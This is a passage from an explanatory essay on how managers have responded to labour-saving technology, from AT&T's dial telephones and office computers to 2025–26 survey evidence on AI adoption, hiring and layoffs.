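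| Answer | Neutral video | Job-loss video |
|---|---|---|
| Very or extremely likely to speed up AI use | 46% | 32% |
| Would argue for expanding AI | 69% | 51% |
| Would argue for reducing AI | 17% | 25% |
| Very or extremely likely to halt or avoid new AI | 7% | 11% |
| Would add staff in the team's most common job | 50% | 43% |
| Would cut staff in that job | 7% | 11% |
| Would argue for hiring at a planning meeting | 50% | 50% |
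| Would argue for layoffs at that meeting | 4% | 4% |

Most of the change came from managers losing enthusiasm for expanding the use of AI. Few turned against it altogether, and even after the video about half would still have argued for using more of it.

The questions about adding and cutting staff asked what managers would do if they had the authority. The answers therefore reflect wishes more than plans, which makes them rather useful here. Half of the managers who saw the neutral video would have added staff to the most common job in their team, and only 7% would have cut staff from it. This may be because managers like larger departments, but it may also be because their teams have too much work.

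Desired staffing fell mainly among the American managers, by 0.33 standard deviations, compared with a statistically insignificant 0.08 in Britain. The gap between the countries nearly disappeared once Merritt and colleagues adjusted for the characteristics of the managers and their companies, so it may mostly reflect those characteristics.

The productivity video, which mentioned programmers finishing tasks 56% faster with AI, had little effect on average. In Merritt and colleagues' simplest comparison, willingness to argue for AI rose by 0.11 standard deviations, a statistically significant increase, but the result did not hold among the 1,100 managers who had answered every background question. The increase was 0.20 among managers whose teams used AI less than daily and roughly zero where teams used it every day, probably because telling people that a tool works has little effect if they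 already use it regularly.

### Why they pulled back

These managers pulled back from both AI and hiring, which counts against the idea that they were protecting the size of their departments. The best evidence for that idea comes from managers who had expected their teams to grow. Their plans to adopt AI fell by 0.62 standard deviations, compared with 0.26 among the others, perhaps because they feared that AI would give the finance department a reason to cancel the new posts. But their staffing wishes also fell more, by 0.36 compared with 0.08, and managers trying to protect new posts would be unlikely to ask for fewer staff when free to choose.

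Managers compete for posts in the planning meeting in the table. A defender of the theory could point out that they argued for hiring there as much as before, though no harder, after hearing that AI might eliminate jobs in their teams.

In the group that saw the neutral video, managers with larger teams were slightly keener to adopt AI, and the number of people reporting directly to them made no clear difference. This is weak evidence against the theory that managers resist technology that would cut their staff, since those with larger teams have more staff to lose. However, large teams may also have more use for AI.

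Concern for employees is a second possible explanation. In the neutral group, managers who had once been unemployed were noticeably less willing to argue for AI. The job-loss video also increased the weight managers gave to ethics and employees' welfare by 0.16 standard deviations. But when Merritt and colleagues accounted for that change, the fall in plans to adopt AI shrank only from 0.424 to 0.415. Managers with stronger concerns also tended to want more staff, so concern for employees cannot easily explain the fall in the number of staff managers wanted.

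Merritt and colleagues had more success with beliefs about AI's benefits and risks. The job-loss video lowered managers' opinion of the benefits by 0.415 standard deviations. Other things being equal, a manager one standard deviation lower on that opinion had adoption plans 0.389 lower. Multiplying the two gives

0.415 × 0.389 ≈ 0.161

which is 40% of the total fall of 0.403 in this comparison. By the same method, a higher sense of risk accounts for another 31%. The two beliefs together account for only about a fifth of the fall in staffing wishes.

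These percentages look more precise than they are. The managers stated their beliefs after their plans, so some may have been justifying an answer they had just given. The measure of risk also combined a question about whether AI seemed more harmful or risky with one about worries that it would disrupt jobs. A manager who felt sorry for her staff would have scored highly on it, so the calculation cannot separate concern for employees from caution about the technology.

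General caution fits the overall pattern best. A manager who has just heard that AI may disrupt the labour market can reasonably postpone both the software and hiring. Merritt and colleagues suggest that uncertainty could explain the result, but they did not measure it, and caution would explain almost any decision to hold back.

Desired staffing fell by 0.29 standard deviations among managers who already viewed AI positively, and did not fall among the rest. This explanation is more convincing as a result, because managers who think AI works would take a forecast of job losses more seriously and, out of both caution and kindness, might not want to hire someone they would have to dismiss a year later.

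Some of these differences between groups may be due to chance. Merritt and colleagues' main comparison of groups covers five characteristics, four outcomes and two videos, which makes 40 tests. Chance alone would produce about two statistically significant differences, and they found six. The results for hiring plans and views of AI are among the strongest of the six, so they are probably not all flukes, but they should be replicated before anyone relies on them.

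Managers may also have feared for their own jobs, since most are white-collar workers, the group most at risk according to the video. Merritt and colleagues did not ask directly about managers' own job security, so the experiment cannot test whether managers were protecting their own jobs as a group.

Managers may not act on the intentions they state in an online survey, and the video's effect may fade. According to Merritt and colleagues, job losses had already become the dominant theme in news about AI, yet before watching anything about 70% of these managers expected their teams to use more AI over the next year. A frightening two-minute video may matter less once a manager is back at work with a deadline and an executive who wants results.

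Still, managers who could act on their doubts seemed no less wary. Plans to adopt AI fell by 0.53 standard deviations where the team had most of the say over technology, compared with 0.39 elsewhere. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the results don't suggest that only powerless managers would pull back.

### Threats to the manager's own role

The head of claims could suffer all three losses that Narayandas and Zhang describe: he might be left only monitoring the software, lose decisions to the data team, and end up with 25 handlers instead of 40. If they are right, he could resist a system that took away his decisions more strongly than one that replaced 15 of his handlers, and a promise to protect every job in the department would not win him over.

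Narayandas and Zhang propose five remedies and think a company needs all of them together:

- redefining the manager's role around harder judgements
- giving the manager a right to override the system
- presenting AI as an aid instead of a substitute
- making a credible promise of a future role
- having a senior executive take responsibility for the change

Letting managers overrule the software would not be enough, because a manager with nothing else to do will still feel useless.

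The override could also defeat the software's purpose. A head of claims who may overrule any settlement can keep 40 people busy doing so. The company would get his approval quickly but then wait years for the saving, which might suit a software supplier better than its customer.

The Harvard Business School AI Institute gives no evidence that the remedies work. A company could test the override by offering the same software to similar departments, with an override right in only half of them. A year later, it could compare how many department heads in each group had approved the software and how much work the software had taken over.

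### Managers with no time

Managers may also delay AI because they are overworked. One example comes from interviews with partners, managers and junior consultants at two consulting firms, published by the American Association for Physician Leadership. The juniors said that desktop research that once took days now took half an hour, and the partners were planning new services and leaner teams. The managers had to check the AI's work, teach juniors how to use it and answer clients' questions about it, while still meeting the same delivery targets.

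Managers can slow a new technology down without wanting to protect anyone's job. Suppose a team used to produce 10 reports a week and its manager spent an hour checking each one. With AI the team drafts 20, and each takes an hour and a half to check because the errors are harder to spot. Checking then takes the manager 30 hours a week instead of 10, so the manager might limit how many AI drafts the team may produce.

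Incentives made this worse, because both firms still rewarded billable hours and individual output and gave little credit for coaching or for sharing a method that worked. Billable hours are somewhat like the Pakistani cutters' piece rates, since a consultant who spends a morning learning a new tool has less to bill that day. Some employees used AI but avoided admitting it, which is almost the reverse of symbolic adoption.

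Few of the partners knew how AI had changed the daily work, so the managers decided by themselves when its output was good enough to send to a client. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the managers had acquired real authority because nobody above them was using it. Several seem to have found it a burden, and they reported some relief when leaders joined their working sessions.

Executives may also overestimate how enthusiastic their staff are about AI. The article cites a Boston Consulting Group survey in which executives were about twice as likely as ordinary employees to describe staff as enthusiastic. An executive who makes this mistake will tend to suspect obstruction when a project runs late.

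Overload also weakens managers' control, because an overloaded manager has no time to check how junior staff work, just as an overloaded executive has no time to check the manager. Among the managers surveyed by Merritt and colleagues, 61% said that at least half of their team used AI every week. Some of that use no doubt had official approval, but a junior employee who can use AI to finish three days' research in a morning has little reason to wait for approval.

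The interviews are too few to show how common overload is, and consulting is an unusual business. Managers are also far more likely to tell a researcher that they are overworked than that they are protecting their departments. Better evidence comes from some teams that did well after their leaders temporarily lowered targets for billable work, set aside time for learning and collected useful methods in one searchable place. Those teams may already have had better leaders. But an executive who suspects a manager of stalling could try the same changes for three months, since a lighter workload should speed up a manager who lacked time and make little difference to one who was protecting jobs.

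## What managers did with earlier labour-saving machines

Burnham's "classic example" of a company under management control was the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T), whose shares were so widely scattered that no owner could direct it. In the 1920s it employed more people than any other American company, and over half of them were telephone operators. AT&T's managers were extremely slow to replace the operators with machines, as one would expect if managers with that much freedom protect their staff, but that was probably not the reason for the delay.

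### Ninety years at the switchboard

Early telephone operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. In 1889, Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented a mechanical switch that did this, allegedly because the local operator was married to a competitor and was diverting his calls. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) traces AT&T's adoption of mechanical switching. The company installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. The share of its telephones on dial reached 32% in 1930 and 60% in 1940, but it did not replace its last local operators, on Santa Catalina Island in California, until June 1978.

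Managers look most resistant to automatic switching in its first thirty years. According to a history by the Richmond Fed, Strowger offered his switch to the Bell System, AT&T's group of companies, but got no reply. Bell's managers thought that human operators gave a more flexible and intelligent service, and they disliked making customers do the dialling. Some small independent telephone companies bought Strowger's switches, mainly for rural exchanges where it was hard to staff a switchboard all night.

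AT&T's engineers tried out automatic switching equipment in the early 1900s and found that it neither saved much money nor improved the service. From 1907 they tested it almost continuously. In 1917 they advised the regional companies to install it in large cities, and expected it to reduce the number of operators needed by 70–80%. The head office of a company with no dominant owner was thus recommending a machine that would replace most of its largest group of employees.

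AT&T automated its telephone exchanges partly because operators had become hard to manage and to find. A network with Q subscribers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, so 45,000 subscribers have more than a billion. Manual exchanges in big cities became slower and less accurate as they grew, and the number of operators rose faster than the number of subscribers. AT&T hired mostly young women who met strict requirements. In an internal memorandum of 1930, it warned that at the current rate of growth it would soon need most of the eligible women.

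### What had to change besides the switch

Feigenbaum and Gross attribute much of the early delay to everything else that depended on the operator. She helped callers who were lost, timed their calls and wrote the billing tickets. Callers asked for a line by its exchange name and four digits, and nobody could dial the name until AT&T put letters next to the numbers. The company also needed new handsets, directories, buildings and accounts. It had to use newspapers, radio and cinema to teach customers to dial, and regulators had to approve any change in prices.

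Feigenbaum and Gross put this into a model. Every activity of the company, such as billing, combines a task of its own with the shared task of connecting calls. Leaving aside a factor for the number of activities, the cost of one activity is

g = 1 − (α/2) × (number of the two tasks automated) − β (if both tasks use the same method)

Here α is the saving from automating both tasks, and β is the benefit of having them fit together. Suppose α is 0.20 and β is 0.15. The activity costs 0.85 when everything is done by hand. Automating only the switching raises the cost to 0.90, because the machine saves 0.10 but the company loses the 0.15. Automating both tasks lowers the cost to 0.65. In general, a company that automates only the switching loses money whenever β is greater than α/2.

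On these figures, a manager who rejected the switch in 1905 would have been right about the switch itself but would have missed the lower running costs of a full conversion. The company had to redesign the whole system and pay for it to get those savings.

The model does not explain why the conversion took almost sixty more years once AT&T had learned how to do it. Feigenbaum and Gross explain the delay by differences in city size. If the cost of manual service rises with the number of possible connections, a city with 50 times as many subscribers as a town saves roughly 2,500 times as much from a cheaper way of connecting calls. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in their 1910 sample had at least partly converted, compared with 31% of cities ranked between 101 and 500 and 7% of smaller places.

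The big-city telephone exchanges had the most operators to lose, yet they converted to automatic switching first. This fits poorly with the theory that managers protect their staff. But these exchanges also had the most trouble hiring, so their managers may have been giving up positions they could no longer fill.

The regional companies decided which exchanges to convert, and some of their managers were reluctant. AT&T had to persuade those who doubted that dial was reliable or would save money. These managers had real authority because they knew their own exchanges far better than the head office did. Their doubts were reasonable after the early trials, but a manager who simply wanted to keep his operators would have expressed the same doubts.

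Feigenbaum and Gross do not estimate how long this scepticism delayed adoption. Their timing analysis compares cities within the same state, which were usually served by the same regional company, so it could not show whether one company's managers held out longer than another's.

AT&T is also an imperfect test because it was a regulated monopoly. Weak competition should have let its managers overspend on staff, as Williamson's theory of expense preference assumes. But regulators set prices that allowed a certain return on capital, so the company could use expensive equipment to justify higher rates. Most managers don't have this reason to favour machines. The delay was also long at state-run telephone services. Those in Britain and Australia both opened their first automatic exchanges in 1912, but Britain closed its last manual one in 1976 and Australia in 1991.

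### Managers after the dial arrived

To find out who gained and lost jobs, Feigenbaum and Gross searched more than 26,000 newspaper pages for the dates when towns switched to dial telephones, then matched those dates to census records from 1910 to 1940. Their main analysis covers 2,846 places with up to 100,000 people, 261 of which converted before the 1940 census. It compares the change in telephone employment after a conversion with the change over the same years in places that had not converted.

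| Telephone employees | Change after conversion |
|---|---|
| Women operators | down about 36% |
| All employees | down about 23% |
| Women clerks | up about 11% |
| Male electrical engineers | up about 14% |
| Managers | up about 9% |

(Feigenbaum and Gross describe the fall in operators as nearly 50%, but their estimate is in logarithms and works out at 36%.)

The number of managers rose slightly, from a low base, while their staff shrank. Managers had averaged about 22 employees each, and conversion to the dial reduced that average by about 13. The change was therefore a serious threat to managers who cared about how many subordinates they had, but no threat to those who cared about the number of managers.

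These figures may not count the supervisors who lost the most as managers. AT&T's 1917 job classification put chief operators and supervisors, who ran the switchboard room, in the same class as the operators. If the census clerks did the same, a chief operator whose post disappeared along with her staff would appear in the figures as one fewer operator. The managers whose numbers grew may have been different people, such as those in charge of the whole exchange.

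Public opposition came mainly from workers. In 1940 the Temporary National Economic Committee, which had also counted the owners of large companies, heard AT&T's executives defend mechanisation against representatives of the operators' unions. The operators had good reason to object. *Answering the Call of Automation*, by Feigenbaum and Gross, found that women who were operators when the dial arrived were more likely, ten years later, to be in lower-paid work or to have no job. Employment among later generations of young women did not fall, because clerical and service jobs replaced those at the switchboard.

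### The forecast that middle managers would disappear

Unlike the telephone switch, which replaced workers, the computer seemed likely to replace managers. In 1958 Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler forecast in the *Harvard Business Review* that it would do so by the 1980s. They reasoned that middle managers mostly carry information between the top of a company and the people who run its operations, making routine decisions along the way, and that a computer could do both. They expected most of the remaining middle managers to move down into more routine jobs and a few to move up, leaving a company shaped like an hourglass.

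In *From Middle Management to Knowledge Organization*, the management writer Peter Drucker later wrote that very few predictions had failed "so fast and so completely" as the one that middle management would disappear. He dated the start of a twenty-year boom in middle management to the time when experts were announcing its end. In another essay, *Slimming Management's Midriff*, he wrote that the middle layers in many companies had grown three or four times as fast as sales.

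In 1988 Drucker made a similar forecast himself, expecting American companies to lose over 60% of their middle managers within a decade. Dawn's *Rise of the managers* (2016), reprinted from the *Harvard Business Review*, reports that the number of American managers, supervisors and their support staff instead grew by 90% between 1983 and 2014, while total employment grew by about 45%. Gavett and Sawhney (2025), in *What's the Future of Middle Management?*, also note that middle managers' share of the American workforce has risen.

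This growth could have happened because managers controlled the computers and used them to increase their own numbers, or because companies became more complicated or gave out the title of manager more freely. National totals cannot show which explanation is correct, or how many managers there would have been without computers.

In *The Impact of Computers on the Employment of Clerks and Managers*, Osterman (1986) compared industries that had installed different amounts of computing power and found that computers substantially reduced the employment of both clerks and managers between 1972 and 1978. The largest losses came in the first few years, and then employment partly recovered. Osterman had expected some recovery because computers lower the cost of each unit, so companies produce more, and because they lead companies to reorganise in ways that require new staff.

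The apparent effect of a new technology can depend on when it is studied. A researcher who visited an industry two years after the computers arrived would have reported that Leavitt and Whisler were right, while one who came five years later might have been less sure. Osterman's data describe whole industries, so they cannot show whether the companies that cut managers were the same ones that later hired more, or whether the new managers had useful work to do.

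### Sixteen studies that disagreed

Studies of individual organisations reached contradictory conclusions about how computers affected the number of middle managers. *The Impact of Information Technology on Middle Managers* (Pinsonneault and Kraemer, 1993) reviewed sixteen studies. Seven reported or implied that computers reduced the number, and nine that computers increased it.

Whisler interviewed people at 19 insurance companies and found that computers had removed levels of management, as he had predicted. At a shoe manufacturer, by contrast, the number of clerks fell by 17% while that of managers rose by more than 22%. A study of 254 state and local governments found that automation was associated with more levels of management. Pinsonneault and Kraemer thought that the studies reporting increases were somewhat better, but they hesitated to conclude that either side was right, partly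 because hardly any of the researchers had defined "middle manager".

The sociologist Peter Blau and his colleagues studied 110 manufacturers in New Jersey. They found that decisions tended to move down to the plant when it had its own computer, and up to head office when the computer was there.

Pinsonneault and Kraemer concluded that computing's effect on the number of middle managers depends on who controls computing and who makes the organisation's other decisions. Top managers who control computing will use it to remove middle managers, both to save money and because middle managers can withhold or distort information. Middle managers who control it will use it to expand their units, because, they argued, middle managers' pay, status and power depend on the size of the unit they run. If top managers make the other decisions, middle managers' jobs are routine and a computer can do much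 of the work. Middle managers who make those decisions themselves are harder to replace because their jobs require judgement.

| | Top makes most other decisions | Middle makes most other decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Top controls computing | Large fall in middle managers | Small fall |
| Middle controls computing | Small rise | Large rise |

Parkinson's official wanted subordinates and feared rivals. In a tall hierarchy, that is mostly compatible with a middle manager wanting more middle managers, because some of them would work under him. Pinsonneault and Kraemer count both division heads and the section heads below them as middle managers, so a division head who gets two more section heads has enlarged both his own staff and the ranks of management.

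The management consultants Butler Cox Foundation (1987) described one company that used computers to centralise work and another that used them to disperse it. The first, an insurer, moved premium collection from its salesforce to a small central department with a computer system. It then cut the salesforce by two-thirds, or 1,000 people, and still sold more insurance. The second, a manufacturer, used cheaper design computers to break up its central research group and distribute it among the product divisions. Consultants choose striking examples, so these two are weak evidence of how often either change happened. But the insurer's head of sales would have had good reason to oppose the new system, and evidently did not prevent it.

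### The test in 155 cities

In *Middle Management Downsizing*, Pinsonneault and Kraemer (1997) tested the theory using a survey of 155 American city governments. Greater use of computers went with fewer middle managers in cities where control of computing and other decisions was centralised, and with more middle managers where it was decentralised.

An invented example shows why earlier researchers might have missed this. Suppose that, among cities of the same size, centralised ones have 100 middle managers if they have few computers and 80 if they have many, while decentralised ones have 100 and 120. A researcher who put all the cities together would find an average of 100 middle managers whether cities had few computers or many, and would report no effect. One who studied only centralised cities would report a large fall.

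This is the best evidence from the computer era that managers shape a technology to suit themselves, but it is far from conclusive. A survey can show that cities with more computers also have more managers without showing which came first. A city that already has many middle managers will probably want more computers for them, and those managers may be powerful enough to insist on choosing the equipment. Complicated services might also lead a city to decentralise its decisions, buy computers and hire managers.

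Motives are even harder to establish. Pinsonneault and Kraemer concluded that the effect of computers depended on "what interests were being served", but counting managers cannot show why a division head hired them. He may have wanted a bigger division, or he may have needed people to read the reports the computer produced. The pattern may also be weaker in companies that face competition.

The result gives only limited support to the claim that managers slow technology down. In the decentralised cities, where middle managers were free to pursue their own interests, greater use of computers was associated with more middle managers. If self-interest explains the pattern, these managers increased their numbers by adopting computers. The cities still bought the machines, though the public may have lost the savings.

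### Why the cuts came when they did

Pinsonneault and Kraemer's case studies suggest that top managers could have cut the middle layers well before they did. One company, a gas distributor they called Energy Inc., had over 95% of its market until 1986, when the government deregulated the industry. Competitors arrived and profits fell. Between 1988 and 1991 the company reduced its middle managers from 173 to 155, while its total workforce grew from 1,318 to 1,397.

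In the division that made gas appliances, for example, a new system let the head of operations see production data that middle managers had handled. The company laid those managers off two years later. Yet most of the computer systems that made the cuts possible had been running before deregulation. This timing fits Williamson's idea that managers carry surplus staff in good years and shed them when profits are threatened. The evidence comes from fifteen interviews at one company, though, and executives explaining a layoff have an obvious reason to blame the market.

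Pinsonneault and Kraemer (2002), in *Exploring the Role of Information Technology in Organizational Downsizing*, studied two Californian cities from 1985 to 1995, using 73 interviews and ten years of budgets. They called the city that invested heavily in computers New City and the other Old City. Revenue rose in both until 1990, then fell sharply because of a recession and cuts in state funding, while the population kept growing.

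| | 1985 | 1990 | 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New City, middle managers | 88 | 113 | 69 |
| New City, operations employees | 506 | 674 | 490 |
| Old City, middle managers | 88 | 94 | 71 |
| Old City, operations employees | 593 | 703 | 636 |

In the good years New City installed more computer systems and hired 25 more middle managers. In the bad years it cut 44 middle managers, reducing their number by 39%. "I used downsizing because I had no other option anymore," said the city manager, the appointed official who ran the administration. A new budget system let the city manager watch each department's spending directly, and eliminated two posts. Another system scheduled street repairs and sent out work orders, tasks that middle managers in three departments had been coordinating by hand. The city merged the departments and removed nearly half of their middle managers.

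Old City had far fewer computer systems and still cut its middle managers by 24%, so lack of money seems to have caused the cuts in both cities, and computers seem to have made them deeper or easier in New City. New City's manager said he had not acted sooner because elected officials judged him mostly by the services the public received and hardly at all by efficiency. During the 1980s he had moved a few managers into frontline posts largely because it looked good, and he remarked that small changes in personnel could have "huge perceived effects".

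Old City's experience suggests that staff numbers can be a poor guide to managers' motives. In 1992 the city gave handheld computers to its water meter readers. The devices reduced errors and data entry, but the city had four meter readers both before and after. The job may consist mostly of walking between meters, which the computers did not shorten. That explanation is at least as likely as someone having protected the readers' jobs. The city also had to hire a network specialist when its new systems failed to share files.

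Computing was under central control in both cities, so comparing them cannot confirm the contrast that Pinsonneault and Kraemer found in their survey. The number of middle managers in New City rose in the first half of the decade and fell in the second, although the same kind of officials controlled its computers throughout, so who is in charge cannot explain every change.

### Robots with more workers and fewer managers

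Industrial robots affected staff in almost the opposite way from the telephone dial. In *The Robot Revolution* (2021), Jay Dixon, Bryan Hong and Lynn Wu studied Canadian companies using official records of robot purchases and employment. Companies that invested in robots later had more employees in total but fewer managers, and each remaining supervisor had more people reporting directly to them.

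Dixon, Hong and Wu attribute this to the consistency of robots' work. The quality of hand welding varies, so a supervisor has to check it. A robot makes nearly the same weld every time, so its work needs less checking. They also found that companies with robots moved decisions away from managers, some upwards and some down to the workers. The companies seemed to buy robots more to improve quality than to save on wages.

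Some supervisors lose their posts and the rest get larger teams, as in the call centre where AI took over the rotas and quality checks. With the robots, the plant superintendent also gets a larger workforce. The companies bought the robots, which suggests that the people who expected to gain had the final say, or that nobody asked the others.

The results are associations, and it is especially doubtful that robots caused the rise in employment, because a company that expects to grow will buy robots and hire workers at the same time. The fall in the number of managers is harder to explain that way, since a growing company would ordinarily need more of them. The study covered companies that did invest, so it cannot show how many superintendents persuaded their employers not to buy robots.

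### Civil servants who promoted the machines

Some of the clearest examples of officials who championed labour-saving equipment come from government. The historian Jon Agar describes them in *The Government Machine* (2003), a history of computing in the British state. After the First World War, officials centred on the Treasury began inspecting other departments' offices and recommending typewriters, calculating machines and punched-card equipment, which sorted and counted records by the holes in cards. Their successors, specialists in what the civil service called organisation and methods, promoted the first office computers after the Second World War.

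These officials did not act like bureaucrats defending their clerks, but they had their own interests in mechanisation. The Treasury pays for the staff of every other department, so it gains when they need fewer people. The mechanisers were also experts in a new field, and each machine made their advice more valuable. They resemble Downs's zealots, and they could pursue efficiency without losing their own staff, unlike the head of a department full of clerks.

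The clerks whose work the machines took over were mostly in the lower grades, and many were women. Until 1946 women in the British civil service generally had to resign when they married, so a department could shrink a clerical section within a few years by not replacing those who left. AT&T's operators were also mostly young women, and many did not stay long. A manager who dreads dismissing people would find mechanising these jobs much easier than removing a layer of permanent, middle-aged officials.

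The Internal Revenue Service, the American tax agency, mechanised on a larger scale in the 1960s, when it moved the processing of tax returns to computers. The agency had to review its entire organisation, according to a 1964 government report cited by Feigenbaum and Gross. It gave taxpayers new identification numbers and moved work from local branches to central offices. The number of returns and the complexity of the tax code were growing quickly, so the agency's leaders, like AT&T's, may have been trying to avoid adding staff more than to cut existing staff.

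Agar's history has a bias towards enthusiasts that is hard to correct, because they write memoranda, run trials and keep the results, which make up much of what a historian can read. A department head who thought the Treasury's inspectors were a nuisance could simply be busy when they called, and would leave little record of having resisted.

### Machines that left no record

In most of these cases, the people who chose a machine ranked above the people whose posts it removed. AT&T's head office recommended the dial, and the operators lost their jobs. Vice-presidents and city managers used computers to cut the division and section heads below them, much as senior executives now decide to flatten management at large companies. The Treasury's mechanisers dealt mostly with other departments' clerks. Managers at the top evidently do not protect every job beneath them. These cases don't show whether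 middle managers would protect the jobs below them if left alone, and the 155 cities are the only large body of evidence here on that question.

The machines that companies adopted are a biased sample of those they considered. Suppose that over a century companies consider 100 machines, 40 of which would reduce the staff of the manager who has to approve them. Managers block 30 of those 40 and approve everything else. A historian who studies the 70 adopted machines will find that only 10, or one in seven, reduced the approving manager's staff. The historian may well conclude that managers seldom faced such a choice, when they faced it 40 times and refused 30 times.

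Strowger's unanswered offer is known because his switch eventually succeeded. If an office manager in 1910 told a salesman that his clerks were quick enough already, probably nobody wrote it down. Suppliers' records of lost sales and companies' files of rejected proposals would help to find such refusals, but few historians of automation have used either. Atkin and his colleagues had to supply a better cutting method themselves, then go back to see who was using it, to discover that Pakistani cutters were blocking it.

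Energy Inc. comes closest to a visible case of blocked staff cuts. For years it owned systems that could have replaced some of its middle managers, but it kept them. The middle managers were not holding the technology back, because top managers controlled both the computers and the staffing. The top managers could have ordered the cuts, but they left the arrangement alone until the company lost its secure market and rising profits.

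## AI in companies: who promotes it, who slows it and whose jobs are cut

Historians rarely learn which machines managers turned down, but pollsters and statisticians have surveyed companies about AI for several years. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that their estimates of how many companies use it have differed by more than a factor of ten, partly because they asked different people different questions.

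### How many companies use AI

Every two weeks the U.S. Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. A business counts as a user even if only one employee used AI for one purpose. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (2026) gives the national rate, and Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026) breaks it down by firm size. Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026) covers extra Census questions about what businesses changed in order to use AI. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts employees who use AI rather than businesses. Yotzov and colleagues, with help from central banks, surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

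| Measure | Share | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% | August 2026 | Gallup |
| US employees who use it at least a few times a week | 32% | August 2026 | Gallup |
| US businesses using AI in any function | 24.6% | September–October 2026 | Kent Applied |
| US businesses with 250 or more employees using AI | 40.7% | six-survey average to October 2026 | Willison |
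| Firms in four countries using any AI technology | 69% | November 2025–January 2026 | Yotzov and colleagues |
| US businesses with AI that built new workflows for it | 15% | November 2025–February 2026 | Tabarrok |
| US businesses with AI that changed nothing to use it | 64% | November 2025–February 2026 | Tabarrok |
| US employees, where the employer has AI, who strongly agree it has transformed work there | 14% | May 2026 | Gallup |

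Far more businesses use AI than have reorganised work around it. About 18% of American businesses used AI in the winter of 2025–26, and 15% of those built new workflows, which is less than 3% of all businesses.

Estimates of AI use depend heavily on what the survey asks, as two British surveys from about the same time show. Ingham (2026), in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*, reports that use among British businesses doubled in a year, from 16% to 32%. Yotzov and colleagues put it at 71%, but they gave executives a list that included robotics and machine learning as well as chatbots, and small businesses probably made up less of their sample. Estimates also depend on weighting, since most of the Census figures count a two-person shop the same as a bank. When Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, weighted firms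 by employment, the American rate for that winter was 32% instead of 18%.

### Whether that is slow

AI has spread quickly compared with earlier machines. AT&T took eleven years after its first dial exchange to put 32% of its telephones on dial, and American factories took about two decades around 1900 to raise the share of their power that came from electric motors from 5% to more than half. Less than four years after the release of ChatGPT, 32% of employees were using AI frequently. But opening a chatbot is much easier than rewiring a factory, so it is fairer to compare how far work has been reorganised. By that measure AI is still at an early stage, similar to when AT&T had converted only a few exchanges.

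Businesses' use of AI has also slightly exceeded their own expectations. Bonney and colleagues report that about 18% used AI in April 2026 and that businesses expected the figure to reach 22% by autumn, but it reached 24.6%. If managers were routinely blocking projects that their companies had decided on, use should have fallen short of the plans. This isn't conclusive, because whoever filled in the survey may already have allowed for some obstruction in their forecast, and only about a tenth of businesses replied that winter.

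Companies use AI a lot but seem to have gained little from it so far, and this needs explaining. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 89% of executives reported no effect on productivity over the previous three years, and more than 90% reported none on employment. The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and 28% did not use it at all.

### Rules that tie hiring to AI

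Some top managers have promoted AI by limiting hiring. In April 2025 Tobias Lütke, chief executive of the Canadian e-commerce company Shopify, told employees in a memo that a team asking for more people must first show why AI could not do the work. He also made AI use part of performance reviews. A few weeks later Luis von Ahn of Duolingo, a language-learning app, said that a team would get new posts only if it could not automate more of its work. After public criticism he added that the company was still hiring at the same pace as before. At JPMorgan Chase the finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, said in 2025 that the bank had a strong bias against automatically hiring people to meet every new need.

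A rule like Lütke's reverses the burden of proof. Normally an executive who wants AI to do a job has to show that it can, and the department's manager can block the change by stalling. Under this rule, the manager has to show that AI cannot do the job, and stalling leaves the post empty. The manager still knows the work better than anyone above him, so he can design a test that the software will fail, but he has to do so for each new post.

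The rule may also make managers more reluctant to give up posts. Suppose a manager gives up a post, later needs it back, and would suffer the equivalent of $10,000 in missed targets without it. If her superiors would restore the post nine times in ten, her expected loss is $1,000. If they would restore it only half the time, because she must first prove that AI can't do the work, her expected loss is $5,000. This gives her more reason to keep the post, even though her desire for a large department hasn't changed.

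Executives can get round this reluctance by leaving some vacancies unfilled. If 10% of a department leaves each year and the company fills only two vacancies in three, the department shrinks by about 3% a year without the manager dismissing anyone. Many executives seem to expect something like this. Yotzov and colleagues asked some of the British executives who expected AI to cut jobs how the losses would happen, and they expected about two-thirds of the reduction to come from hiring fewer people.

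### Layoffs attributed to AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed employees find work and tallies announced job cuts, counted 1.2 million American cuts in 2025. Employers attributed about 55,000 of them, under 5%, to AI. *European Employers Face Uncertain Outlook Amid Accelerating AI Adoption* (2026), the law firm Littler's announcement of its annual survey, reports that 28% of European employers are cutting jobs because of AI, up from 13%.

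An employer's account of a layoff is weak evidence of its cause. When Amazon announced 14,000 job cuts in October 2025, its head of human resources said the company needed to be leaner because of AI. Two days later the chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the cuts were driven by "culture", because the company had grown too many layers, and not really by money or, for the moment, AI. Marc Benioff of Salesforce said AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) had let him cut customer support from 9,000 people to about 5,000, but Salesforce sells AI agents and has an interest in promoting them. A company that hired too many people during the pandemic will also sound better to its shareholders if it blames layoffs on new technology rather than on overhiring.

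Other employers have reasons to understate automation's role in job cuts. In 2025 New York State added a box to its layoff notices for companies to tick if automation was a cause, and in the first months no company ticked it. Employers also don't announce the vacancies they leave unfilled.

Surveys of whole companies find very little net effect on employment so far. In the Census supplement described by Tabarrok, 2.0% of businesses said that AI had reduced their employment in the previous six months, 2.3% said that it had increased it, and the rest reported no change. Littler's 28% can be compatible with this, because it would include a company of 5,000 that cut only ten jobs. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three years, and by 1.2% in the United States. American chief executives sounded more optimistic in October 2026.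 The headline of International Business Times' *Nearly 9 In 10 CEOs Expect To Hire More Workers Despite AI* (2026) comes from a survey of 400 of them by the accounting firm KPMG.

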